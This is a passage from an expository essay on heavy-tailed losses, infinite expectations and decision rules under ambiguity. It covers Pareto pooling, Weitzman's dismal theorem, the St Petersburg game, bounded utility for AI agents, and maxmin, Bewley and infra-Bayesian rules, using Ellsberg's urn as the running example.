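| £10,000 to £100,000 | £180 | £2,303 | £6,838 |
| £100,000 to £1 million | £18 | £2,303 | £21,623 |
| £1 million to £10 million | £1.80 | £2,303 | £68,377 |
| All sizes | £2,000 | infinite | infinite |

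When α is 2, very large losses are so rare that they add little to the total. When α is 1, losses ten times as large are a tenth as common, so every row adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. When α is 0.5, the largest losses add the most, even though they are the rarest.

Simple operations can produce such distributions. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of picking a number at random between 0 and 1 and dividing 1 by it. The result exceeds any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x, so it has a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and an infinite mean.

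### Averages that settle slowly or never

Among n independent Pareto losses, the largest is typically about θ × n^(1/α), so it adds about θ × n^(1/α − 1) to the average. When α is below 2, this one loss accounts for much of the error in the average.

When α = 1.5, the mean is 3θ and the variance is infinite. Among 1,000 losses, the largest is typically about 100θ and adds about 0.1θ to the average. Among a million losses, the largest is about 10,000θ and adds about 0.01θ. Cutting the error in the average tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite. It takes 100,000 times as much with α = 1.25, and 100 billion times as much with α = 1.1. An insurer facing losses with α = 1.1 will never collect enough claims to estimate the mean well, even though the mean is finite.

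At α = 1, the effect of the largest loss on the average does not shrink as the number of claims grows. If the smallest loss is £1,000, the average of 100 claims is typically about £6,400, the average of 10,000 claims about £11,000, and the average of a million claims about £15,600. An insurer that set its price from the first hundred claims would probably find it too low, and would probably find each revised price too low as well.

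The torch's landing position, measured in metres, has the Cauchy distribution, with density 1/(π(1 + x²)) and tail index 1. The average of n Cauchy draws has exactly the same distribution as one draw, so the average of a million spins is as likely as a single spin to lie more than 10 metres to the side. Although the distribution is symmetric about zero, its mean is undefined, because the right-hand side of the wall contributes plus infinity and the left-hand side minus infinity. Adding the contributions up to a distance A on both sides gives zero, but adding them up to A on the left and 2A on the right gives a total that approaches about 0.22 metres as A grows.

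The average of n draws from the Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, has the same distribution as n times one draw, so averaging more draws gives a more widely spread result. The time a particle wandering at random along a line takes to first reach a point one metre to its right has a Lévy distribution. To reach a point n metres to the right, the particle must complete n such journeys in succession, so the total time is the sum of n draws. Random wandering takes n² times as long to cover n times the distance, so this sum is distributed like n² times one draw, and the average is distributed like n times one draw.

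Chen and Wang list the standard results that fail for distributions without a finite mean or variance. The law of large numbers requires a finite mean. If losses have an infinite mean, their average grows without limit as more losses are recorded. The ordinary central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal distribution for large pools, requires a finite variance. Without one, the rescaled total usually approaches a non-normal stable distribution, such as the Cauchy or the Lévy.

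Regulators use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases (for example, the worst 1%), to set reserves, but it is infinite whenever the mean loss is. Value at risk, the level that losses exceed in only 1% of cases, remains finite. In the example with a smallest loss of £1,000, it is £100,000 when α is 1 and £10 million when α is 0.5. However, it does not measure how far above that level a loss may go.

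A finite sample average is a useful estimate only if it settles as the sample grows, and some sample averages keep growing. According to Chen and Wang, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot made this point in 1997 to answer the objection that an infinite mean is a mathematical fiction because any real set of records has a finite average. The former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) goes further in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. He argues that most standard statistics rest on theorems designed for thin tails, and that people must adapt these methods to the limited data they have or abandon them.

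That criticism applies to averages and variances more than to probability itself. The median landing position from 10,000 torch spins will be within about 3 centimetres of the point opposite the torch in 95 trials out of 100. Someone who ranks the landing positions instead of averaging them can therefore learn the distribution quite accurately. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranked data whenever an infinite mean is possible. An insurer can use those methods to estimate how often losses exceed £1 million, but not to calculate an expected loss when the distribution has none.

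### Why pooling can increase the danger

Pooling makes an insurer's risk worse when losses follow a Pareto distribution with α at or below 1. In *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) compared one such loss with a portfolio made up of fractions of several independent losses with the same distribution, where the fractions add up to one. They proved that the portfolio is more likely than the single loss to exceed any level above the smallest possible loss.

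The case of two traders shows how the proof works. Each faces a loss of at least 1 with α = 1, and they agree to split the total equally. Each trader's share will be at least x if either loss is at least 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. Each loss reaches that level with probability 1/(2x − 1), so the probability that at least one does is

2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)² = (4x − 3)/(2x − 1)².

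A trader who does not share has a loss of at least x with probability 1/x. The first probability is larger whenever x is greater than 1, because x(4x − 3) exceeds (2x − 1)² by exactly x − 1. The share can also reach x without either loss reaching 2x − 1, so the true difference is larger. The exact probabilities for a smallest loss of £1,000 are as follows.

| Trader's payment exceeds | Without sharing | Sharing equally with one other |
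|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 50% | 63.7% |
| £10,000 | 10% | 11.5% |
| £100,000 | 1% | 1.03% |

Chen and colleagues explain that sharing losses has two opposite effects. Each member of a pool pays a smaller fraction of any one loss but contributes to more losses. In a pool of n people, a member's share exceeds a very high level x mainly when somebody's loss exceeds nx. For each person, a loss that large is n^α times less likely than a loss above x, but there are n people. The member's chance of paying more than x is therefore about n^(1−α) times what it would be alone. In a pool of 100, the chance falls to a hundredth of its original value if α is 2, but rises to ten times that value if α is 0.5. At α = 1 the two effects cancel, and combinations of moderately large losses make sharing riskier than bearing a loss alone.

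In ordinary insurance, pooling makes small payments more likely and large losses less likely. A household with a 1% chance of a £50,000 loss usually pays nothing if it is uninsured. In a large mutual pool, it pays about £500 nearly every year but no longer risks losing £50,000. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) shows that spreading exposure always raises the chance that losses exceed levels close to zero. When losses follow a Pareto distribution with an infinite mean, spreading exposure raises the chance of exceeding every level, so a pool member has small losses more often and gets no protection against large ones.

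This cannot happen when the mean is finite, unless all the losses are identical in every outcome. The mean of a positive loss equals its probability of exceeding x, added up over all positive values of x. If the pooled share were more likely than a single loss to exceed every level, its mean would be higher, but splitting losses equally leaves the mean unchanged. When both means are infinite, comparing them does not rule this out.

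The theorem reverses the reasoning behind insurance. Knight's champagne producer joined with others to turn an unpredictable loss into a steady cost, but for these losses, a bigger pool needs more reserves per member to be equally safe. Sharing identical losses is less dangerous than sharing independent ones, because each member's share then equals a single loss. Chen and Wang describe a model in which people pay others to take on such losses. They may swap whole losses, but at the prices that balance the market, nobody holds a share of several. They may still sell a whole loss to an outside investor who tolerates more risk.

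The conclusion applies only to losses. For profits with the same distribution, such as returns on research projects, spreading investments raises the probability of exceeding any given return. Chen and colleagues also warn that a risk-averse person cannot use expected utility to choose between the single loss and the portfolio, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The reason to prefer the single loss is instead that it is less likely to exceed any given amount.

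### If every loss has a limit

No real loss is infinite. A fire cannot destroy more than all the property in the world, and any loss distribution with an upper limit has a finite mean and variance. Chen and Wang accept this objection to using distributions without a finite mean. However, the mean of a limited distribution depends on the limit chosen.

If losses are measured in units of the smallest loss and every loss above M is capped at M, the mean capped loss is 1 plus the integral of x^(−α) from 1 to M. This equals 1 + ln M when α = 1 and 2√M − 1 when α = 0.5. If the smallest loss is £1,000, M is 1,000 for a cap of £1 million and 1,000,000 for a cap of £1 billion.

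| Tail index | Mean with a £1 million cap | Mean with a £1 billion cap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | £1,999 | £2,000 | 1.0 |
| α = 1.5 | £2,937 | £2,998 | 1.02 |
| α = 1 | £7,908 | £14,816 | 1.9 |
| α = 0.5 | £62,246 | £1,999,000 | 32 |

If α is 2, an insurer can set a fair price without knowing where the limit lies, but if α is 0.5, raising the limit from £1 million to £1 billion multiplies the fair price by about 32. Past claims are little help in choosing between these limits, because only about one loss in 32 exceeds £1 million and only one in a thousand exceeds £1 billion. A small insurer may never have seen a loss near the higher limit.

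An insurer that sets a policy limit knows M exactly, but it may need a very large pool. For losses with α = 1 and a limit of £1 billion, it needs about 900,000 independent policies for the average to be as steady, relative to the mean, as it was for the 10,000 houses. Chen and Wang cite a 2009 model by Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden in which losses are heavy-tailed but bounded. In that model, insurers all benefit from sharing risk when many take part, but when only a few do, they are worse off than if they had not shared, so each may stay out. The policy limit also leaves the largest losses with the policyholder, who still does not know what they will cost on average.

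### Heavy tails from unknown parameters

So far the tail index has been part of the description of the losses. Heavy tails can also come from ignorance. Suppose each loss, in thousands of pounds, exceeds x with probability e^(−rx). This is the exponential distribution, which has a thin tail and a mean of 1/r. The insurer does not know r and gives it an exponential prior with mean 1. Averaging over the possible values of r gives

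P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x).

This distribution has a tail index of 1. Its mean is infinite, even though the mean loss is finite for any given value of r, because the prior allows values of r close to zero, under which losses are enormous. One recorded loss raises the tail index to 2 and makes the mean finite, and each further loss raises the index by 1.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found a case in which no finite amount of data is enough. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in about two centuries. The answer depends on how poor people will be then, because an extra unit is worth more to the poor. Let Y be the logarithm of the ratio of future to present consumption. In a standard model, the value of the extra unit is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion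 to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

If Y has a normal distribution with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected value of e^(−ηY) is e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Weitzman then supposed that people don't know s and must estimate it from n observations. He used a prior proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the unit of measurement. Averaging the normal distribution over the remaining uncertainty about s gives a Student t distribution. It looks much like a normal distribution near the centre, but in the tails its density falls only as fast as |y|^(−(n+k)).

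With ten degrees of freedom, a Student t variable has about one chance in 1.3 million of falling at least ten units below its centre, compared with about one in 10²³ for a standard normal variable. This Student t distribution has a finite mean and variance. But the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the fall in Y, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. The expected value of e^(−ηY) is therefore infinite, however large n is. Weitzman called the general result the "dismal theorem". It holds for many starting distributions besides the normal, because the fat tail comes from uncertainty about the scale.

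Taken literally, the result means that people should sacrifice almost everything today for a little security later. Weitzman did not recommend that, and instead put a floor under consumption, which he derived from how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. With η = 2, if society values its survival at 100 times present consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. The expected value is then finite, but it grows without limit as the floor falls. For any given floor, enough data bring the estimate close to the true value, but no finite amount of data is enough for every floor. As with the capped Pareto loss, the answer depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose.

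William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted that the theorem holds under limited conditions on the uncertainty and on people's preferences. An earlier draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), gives the argument in detail.

Nordhaus's first objection is to the utility function, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. A society with this utility function would pay even if the probability of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

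Nordhaus also showed that a heavy tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. If the reciprocal of consumption has a Pareto tail with index k, expected utility is finite as long as risk aversion is below k + 1. Using output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, he estimated k at about 4.2 for falls of more than 15%, and about 2.4 for the largest falls. With k = 3, expected utility would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered higher than normal. Weitzman had used 2. But Nordhaus assumed a Pareto tail for consumption itself, while Weitzman assumed a heavy tail for its logarithm, which makes extreme poverty far more likely. Countries that collapsed after 1950 could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so their record may be a poor guide to a worldwide collapse.

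Nordhaus's third objection is that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they make no difference to what people should do, even if the expected loss from them is infinite. The objection is strong because a decision depends on how the available policies differ. But it applies only when the policies lead to the same outcomes in the extreme tail, and cutting emissions presumably changes the chance of extreme warming.

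Nordhaus also thought that physical evidence could put an upper limit on warming. He used Antarctic ice cores to derive a limit of about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not be enough, because nobody knows how much damage such warming would do. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to their particular form. A later paper, *Testing the dismal theorem*, looked for heavy tails in estimates of the economic cost of carbon emissions. Two of three widely used models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, and previously published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

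The first part of Weitzman's argument is stronger than the second. Uncertainty about the scale of a distribution makes extreme outcomes more probable, so an insurer that uses only its best estimate of s will underprice cover against them. But the infinite expectation also requires a utility function with no lower limit, and Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good reason to doubt that anyone has one.

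### The St Petersburg game and unbounded utility

Mathematicians encountered infinite expectations in the eighteenth century through a gambling puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 2^(−n), so each possible value of n adds 2^(−n) × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. Yet according to Chen and Wang, few people would pay more than $20 to play.

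The prize in the St Petersburg game has a tail index of 1, and capping it has the same effect as before. If the casino can pay at most 2ᴺ dollars, the expected prize is N + 1 dollars. A game is therefore worth $21 if the casino has about $1 million, and $31 if it has about $1 billion. A casino with unlimited funds would still have no fair price. The average payout per game tends to rise by about a dollar each time the number of games doubles. Vincent proves a result about averages of St Petersburg games that is related to the theorem on spreading losses.

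Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value money by its logarithm, so that doubling any fortune adds the same amount of satisfaction. The expected logarithm of the prize equals the logarithm of $4, so a player with no other wealth would value the game at $4. This solves the puzzle for that set of prizes, but if the prize after n tosses is instead e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its logarithm is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite. Such a game exists for any utility function that has no upper limit.

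A player who doubts that any casino would offer these prizes can still have an expected utility that does not converge, if their beliefs follow Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Peter de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) that under priors of this type, a computable utility function has a convergent expected value if and only if it is bounded.

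The proof relies on the fact that short programs can describe enormous utilities. Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes a world in which some act brings a utility of 10^1,000. Its weight is 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), so it adds about 10^699 to the expected utility of the act. A slightly longer program can describe a world with a utility of 10 raised to the power 10^1,000, and because its weight is only a little smaller, it adds vastly more. The largest number that an n-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function of n, while the weight only halves with each extra bit. De Blanc used this to construct a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

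Evidence does not solve the problem, because infinitely many hypotheses of this kind agree with any finite set of observations. But de Blanc's result requires a positive probability for every computable function that fits the known values. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant proposed a set of possible worlds that seemed to avoid the divergence, and another replied that the proposal did not meet this requirement.

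*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), a later paper, concludes that an agent with such a prior cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility function is unbounded, computable and dependent on what it perceives. De Blanc lists four possible changes. The utility function could depend on more than the agent's perceptions, though expected utility might still diverge. It could be uncomputable, but it would then be of little practical use. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, but this gives up the main attraction of Solomonoff's method. De Blanc suggests that the simplest change may be to bound the utility function. If utility always lies between −1 and 1, a hypothesis with probability p can change the expected value by at most p, so the sum always converges.

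The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's full set of axioms, including the technical condition on acts with infinitely many consequences, implies that utility is bounded. An agent that satisfies those axioms therefore never assigns infinite expected utility to an act.

Someone still has to choose the bound, and that choice can decide how the agent acts. Suppose an agent values a prize of size x at x/(x + K), which is always below 1. It must choose between a certain prize of 1 and a one-in-a-billion chance of an astronomically large prize. The certain prize is worth 1/(1 + K), and the gamble is worth almost exactly one billionth. With the same probabilities, the agent takes the certain prize if K is below about a billion and the gamble if K is higher.

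## Rules for choosing when no single distribution is justified

Bounding utility keeps expected values finite, but calculating them still requires probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described a case of ambiguity, where the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg asked people to bet on the color of one ball drawn at random. They chose first between betting on red and betting on black, and then, with the same urn, between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". A winning bet paid $100 and a losing one paid nothing.

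Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No probability distribution fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for red, black and yellow. Someone who maximises expected utility has the first preference only if r > b, and the second only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. The size of the prize and the person's attitude to risk make no difference, because every bet has the same two possible results and only the chance of winning varies.

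The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so that amount should not affect which bet people prefer, yet changing it reverses their preference. Savage had concluded that his own answers to Allais's lotteries were mistaken. But Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, kept their choices about the urn after reconsidering them.

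### The worst expected value

In both cases these people take the bet whose odds they know. A bet on red has exactly 30 winning balls, and a bet on "black or yellow" has exactly 60. If the prize is $90 instead of $100, a bet's expected winnings in dollars equal its number of winning balls. A bet on black is then worth between $0 and $60, and a bet on "red or yellow" between $30 and $90. The examples below treat utility as equal to money.

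One way to represent this knowledge is to keep a distribution for every possible composition of the urn. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) calls such a set of distributions a credal set, and defines an event's lower and upper probabilities as its smallest and largest probabilities in the set. Red's lower and upper probabilities are both 1/3, while black's are 0 and 2/3. A single distribution that gives each colour 1/3 would not show whether the person using it had counted 30 black balls or had never looked.

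The maxmin rule values an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set C:

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], over all p in C.

The rule assigns $30 to red, $0 to black, $30 to "red or yellow" and $60 to "black or yellow", so it produces the common choices of red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Comparing only the worst payoffs would not produce these choices, because all four bets can lose.

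Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Under the independence axiom of standard theory, mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third act has the same known odds in every state, because other mixtures can remove ambiguity. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a worst expected value of $0, but if a fair coin decides which bet counts, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. They also assumed that people like such hedges, or at least do not mind them. These axioms and some standard conditions hold exactly when a person follows the maxmin rule for some closed and convex set of distributions, meaning one that includes its limits and every weighted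 average of its members.

The rule's main defect is its extreme caution. It values the bet on black at nothing, so it prefers any ticket that wins on even one known ball in 90. Ellsberg observed that people accept slightly worse odds to avoid ambiguity, but change their minds once the known odds become bad enough. His own rule averages a best estimate with the worst case:

index = ρ × estimate + (1 − ρ) × minimum,

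where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. With ρ = 1/4 and an estimate of 30 black balls, black is worth $7.50 and "red or yellow" $37.50. The person still makes the common choices, but would prefer the bet on black to a ticket with known odds worth less than $7.50.

### Keeping the status quo

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, gave up the assumption that a person can rank any two acts. Under his rule a person prefers f to g only if every distribution agrees:

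E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)], for every p in C.

If the distributions rank the options differently, the person keeps what they already have. Someone with a red ticket will not swap it for a black one, because the urn may hold fewer than 30 black balls, and someone with a black ticket will not swap it for a red one, because the urn may hold more than 30. The same happens with the other two bets.

Bewley's rule and maxmin give different predictions for insurance. Suppose an insurer and a household both think the chance of a £50,000 loss is between 1% and 3%, so the expected loss is between £500 and £1,500. If we ignore expenses and ordinary dislike of risk, then under Bewley's rule the insurer sells only for more than £1,500 and the household buys only for less than £500, so they make no deal. Under maxmin, the insurer needs at least £1,500, and the household will pay up to £1,500 because its expected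 loss without cover could be that high. If the household also dislikes risk, it will pay more, which leaves room for a loading. Bewley's rule could therefore explain why a market in cover for a new risk fails to appear even when both sides have the same information.

The main defect of Bewley's rule is that it often leaves the decision open. Bewley acknowledges that nobody can predict a person's choices from these preferences alone. Two people with the same beliefs and tastes may end up with different tickets because they started with different ones. He also says that staying with the status quo is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality but not required by it. Staying with the status quo does protect people who would otherwise choose haphazardly between acts they could not rank, and who might then pay for a series of swaps that brought them back to where they began.

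*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows that one person can use both Bewley's rule and maxmin with the same set of distributions. Bewley's rule identifies the choices that the person could convince others are right. Maxmin then settles the remaining cases, provided the person chooses known odds whenever nobody can show that the ambiguous act is at least as good. The paper calls this assumption demanding and discusses ways to relax it, such as applying maxmin to a smaller set.

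### Weighting the distributions

An observer who sees a maxmin chooser become more cautious cannot tell whether they now think more compositions are possible or have simply come to dislike ambiguity more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separated the two. Their rule is

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)]), summed over the distributions p.

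Here μ(p) is the person's probability that p is the right distribution, and φ is an increasing function that expresses their attitude to ambiguity. If φ flattens as its input rises, a bad distribution lowers the total by more than an equally likely good one raises it.

Suppose a person gives all 61 compositions equal weight and φ is the square root. Converted back into dollars, a bet on black is worth $26.41 and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth $58.65. These are less than the $30 and $60 values of the bets with known odds, so the person again makes the common choices. As Klibanoff and colleagues explain, a person with a straight-line φ chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would, and maxmin is the extreme case of unlimited aversion to ambiguity.

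The main defect of the smooth model is that it needs μ, a probability for each distribution, which people facing ambiguity may have no good basis for assigning. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the model a later foundation for when the person believes data could eventually reveal the true distribution. Repeated draws from an urn would reveal its composition, but no such data exist for an event that happens once.

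### The largest regret

Regret is the amount by which an act falls short of the best available one. Minimax regret chooses the act with the smallest maximum regret:

R(f) = max over p in C of [ max over g of E_p[u(g)] − E_p[u(f)] ],

where g ranges over the available acts. If all 60 uncertain balls are black, a person who bet on red has given up $30 of expected winnings. If none are, a person who bet on black has also given up $30. The rule is therefore indifferent between red and black, and a similar calculation makes it indifferent between the other two bets. Ellsberg had already pointed out that regret cannot explain the common choices.

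Only the extreme compositions mattered in this calculation. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a related result for learning agents. Their minimax regret is the same whether the worst case ranges over single environments or over beliefs about them.

The rule's main defect is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the black ticket pays $93. Its maximum regret is still $30, while the maximum regret for red rises to $32, so the rule selects black. Now add a yellow ticket that pays $90. If the urn holds no black balls, the yellow ticket is worth $60, so the maximum regret for black rises to $60. The maximum regret is still $32 for red and is $62 for yellow, so the rule now selects red.

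| Rule | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | $30 | $0 | $30 | $60 | Red; black or yellow |
| Bewley | $30 | $0 to $60 | $30 to $90 | $60 | Keep the ticket already held |
| Smooth model, square root | $30 | $26.41 | $58.65 | $60 | Red; black or yellow |
| Maximum regret within each pair | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 | Indifferent in both |
| Bayesian, equal weights | $30 | $30 | $60 | $60 | Indifferent in both |

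### A prior over distributions

The last row of the table shows the Bayesian reply that a prior over the compositions does everything a set of distributions does. With equal weights, this prior gives black and yellow a probability of 1/3 each. Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian objecting that this average already includes the bad compositions, so maxmin counts them twice. His cautious chooser answers that the weights have very little evidence behind them, and says they are good enough for betting pennies but not for high stakes.

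A prior has many of the same effects. It allows learning, because each ball drawn and put back shifts weight towards some compositions of the urn. It can also produce caution when many bets depend on one unknown. Suppose a person must place the same bet on each of 1,000 draws, replacing the ball each time. Betting on red will bring in close to $30 a draw, while betting on black will bring in close to $1 a draw for every black ball in the urn, which could be anything from $0 to $60. A Bayesian who dislikes risk therefore prefers red, and prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason. If their utility is the square root of their total winnings, the four bets are worth almost exactly what the smooth model gives for a single draw.

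An insurer with a large pool and an unknown rate of loss is in this position, and the Bayesian reply is strong in its case. The reply is weaker for a single draw, where no prior can produce the common choices, although a Bayesian may call those choices a mistake. The reply also fails if the prior gives no weight to anything like the truth, as with the insurer that did not know about the dam.

### When news arrives

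People who choose using a set of distributions can make trades that lose money whatever happens if they learn something between decisions. Suppose a maxmin chooser holds a "red or yellow" ticket and pays $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". Someone then draws the ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is not, the chance that it is red is between 1/3 and 1, depending on the composition, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3. The chooser now prefers red and pays another $1 to swap back, having spent $2 to end up with the original ticket. If the ball is yellow, both tickets win and the first $1 was wasted.

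New information can also widen a set of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds only black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tosses a fair coin, then reports only whether the results match, where heads matches black and tails matches yellow. Before the report, the probability of heads is exactly 1/2. If the results match, it becomes the unknown share of black balls, and if they don't, it becomes the share of yellow balls. Either way, it could now be anything from 0 to 1. A Bayesian who treats the two colours symmetrically stays at 1/2.

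Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin choices stay consistent if the set of distributions is "rectangular", meaning that any probabilities for the news can go with any probabilities for what follows it. Making Ellsberg's set rectangular requires combining every possible chance of "not yellow" with every possible chance of red given "not yellow". The probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though the person knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. Maxmin now chooses "red or yellow" from the start, which makes the person's choices consistent, but only because the new set ignores the known share of red balls.

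Robust Markov decision processes use sets of this kind. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states a system can be in, the actions available, the reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. The robust version replaces those probabilities with a set P(s, a) for each state s and action a. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over a, min over p in P(s, a), of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′)V(s′) ],

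where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. One can solve the equation by starting from the last decision and working backwards.

Suppose a cargo is worth £100,000 if it survives two sea passages, each with a chance of success between 80% and 95%. After the first passage, the cargo's worst expected value is £80,000, so at the start it is 0.8 × £80,000 = £64,000. A direct route with a known 70% chance of success has an expected value of £70,000, so a decision-maker who maximises the worst expected value takes the direct route. If each passage had a 90% chance of success, the two-passage route would have had an expected value of £81,000.

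### Learning part of an environment

Most work on robust decision processes takes the sets of distributions as given, or builds them around a roughly accurate simulation. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies agents that must learn the sets from the real environment. Theorems about learning usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent.

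Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who wrote under the name Diffractor, designed infra-Bayesianism to do without this assumption. Their series of posts on it begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in this theory describes only some features of the environment. A household robot might have fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only a set of distributions for what people do.

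A hypothesis M maps each action a to a closed convex set M(a) of distributions over what the agent may observe. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in that set. The distribution may change at every step within the set, even in response to the agent's past actions. Several hypotheses can be true at once.

Suppose someone refills Ellsberg's urn before every draw with 30 red balls and at least 40 black ones. The hypotheses "at least 20 black" and "at least 40 black" are both true, and the second guarantees $40 a draw from betting on black. An agent can learn this without learning how the number of black balls varies between 40 and 60. A Bayesian who wrongly assumed a fixed composition would probably also bet on black here, but theorems that assume realizability would not guarantee that it would.

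Appel and Kosoy measure success by the agent's regret against a true hypothesis over T rounds:

regret = T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward),

taking the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually matches or exceeds the guarantee. They do not use the more common comparison with the best action in hindsight, because in some robust decision processes that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

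For an environment with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they proved that regret can be kept to about H × √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound was H² × ∛(SAT²). The new bound is much lower for large T. Under it, cutting the average regret per episode tenfold takes about 100 times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times under the old one. For a simpler class of problems, which Kosoy had studied in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), they made regret grow in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T.

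Infra-Bayesianism also has an updating rule that avoids the losing swaps in Ellsberg's urn. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the rule. Each member of the set consists of a weighted distribution and an offset, a fixed amount added to the expected value. When news rules out some outcomes, the agent adds to the offset what they would have contributed to the expected value, instead of discarding it. Suppose the urn has k black balls and the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow. Both tickets would have won on yellow, so the offset is 60 − k dollars. The "black or yellow" ticket is worth k + (60 − k) = $60 whatever k is. The "red or yellow" ticket is worth 30 + (60 − k) dollars, which may be as little as $30. The agent therefore keeps its "black or yellow" ticket.

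This consistency makes the agent's choice between red and black depend on what yellow would have paid, even though the agent knows that the ball is not yellow. If yellow had paid nothing on either ticket, the offset would be zero and the agent would choose red after the same news. A Bayesian's choice would not depend on yellow's payout. Someone who cares about following the best plan made in advance may accept this dependence, but someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities matter will not. Aryal and colleagues have built and tested a small agent that uses the rule.

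### Lost benefits and the edge of the set

Sunstein (2024) sides with Knight, but *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* warns regulators against always eliminating the worst case. Doing so may impose high costs and risks, create new uncertain risks, or eliminate large benefits, including possible "miracles". The first two problems mainly affect a crude version of the rule that considers only the worst result of acting. Maxmin compares the worst expected value of every option, including doing nothing, so it can account for those costs and risks.

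Maxmin itself can lead a person to give up large benefits. Suppose a person can have $1 for certain or a ticket that pays $9 million if a ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is black. The ticket's expected value could be as high as $6 million, but maxmin recommends the dollar because the urn may contain no black balls. Minimax regret recommends the ticket because the most a person can regret choosing it is $1. Ellsberg's rule also recommends the ticket if the person has even slight confidence in an estimate of 30 black balls. An infra-Bayesian agent with many draws ahead of it could discover that black usually wins, but someone who can choose only once can't learn this way.

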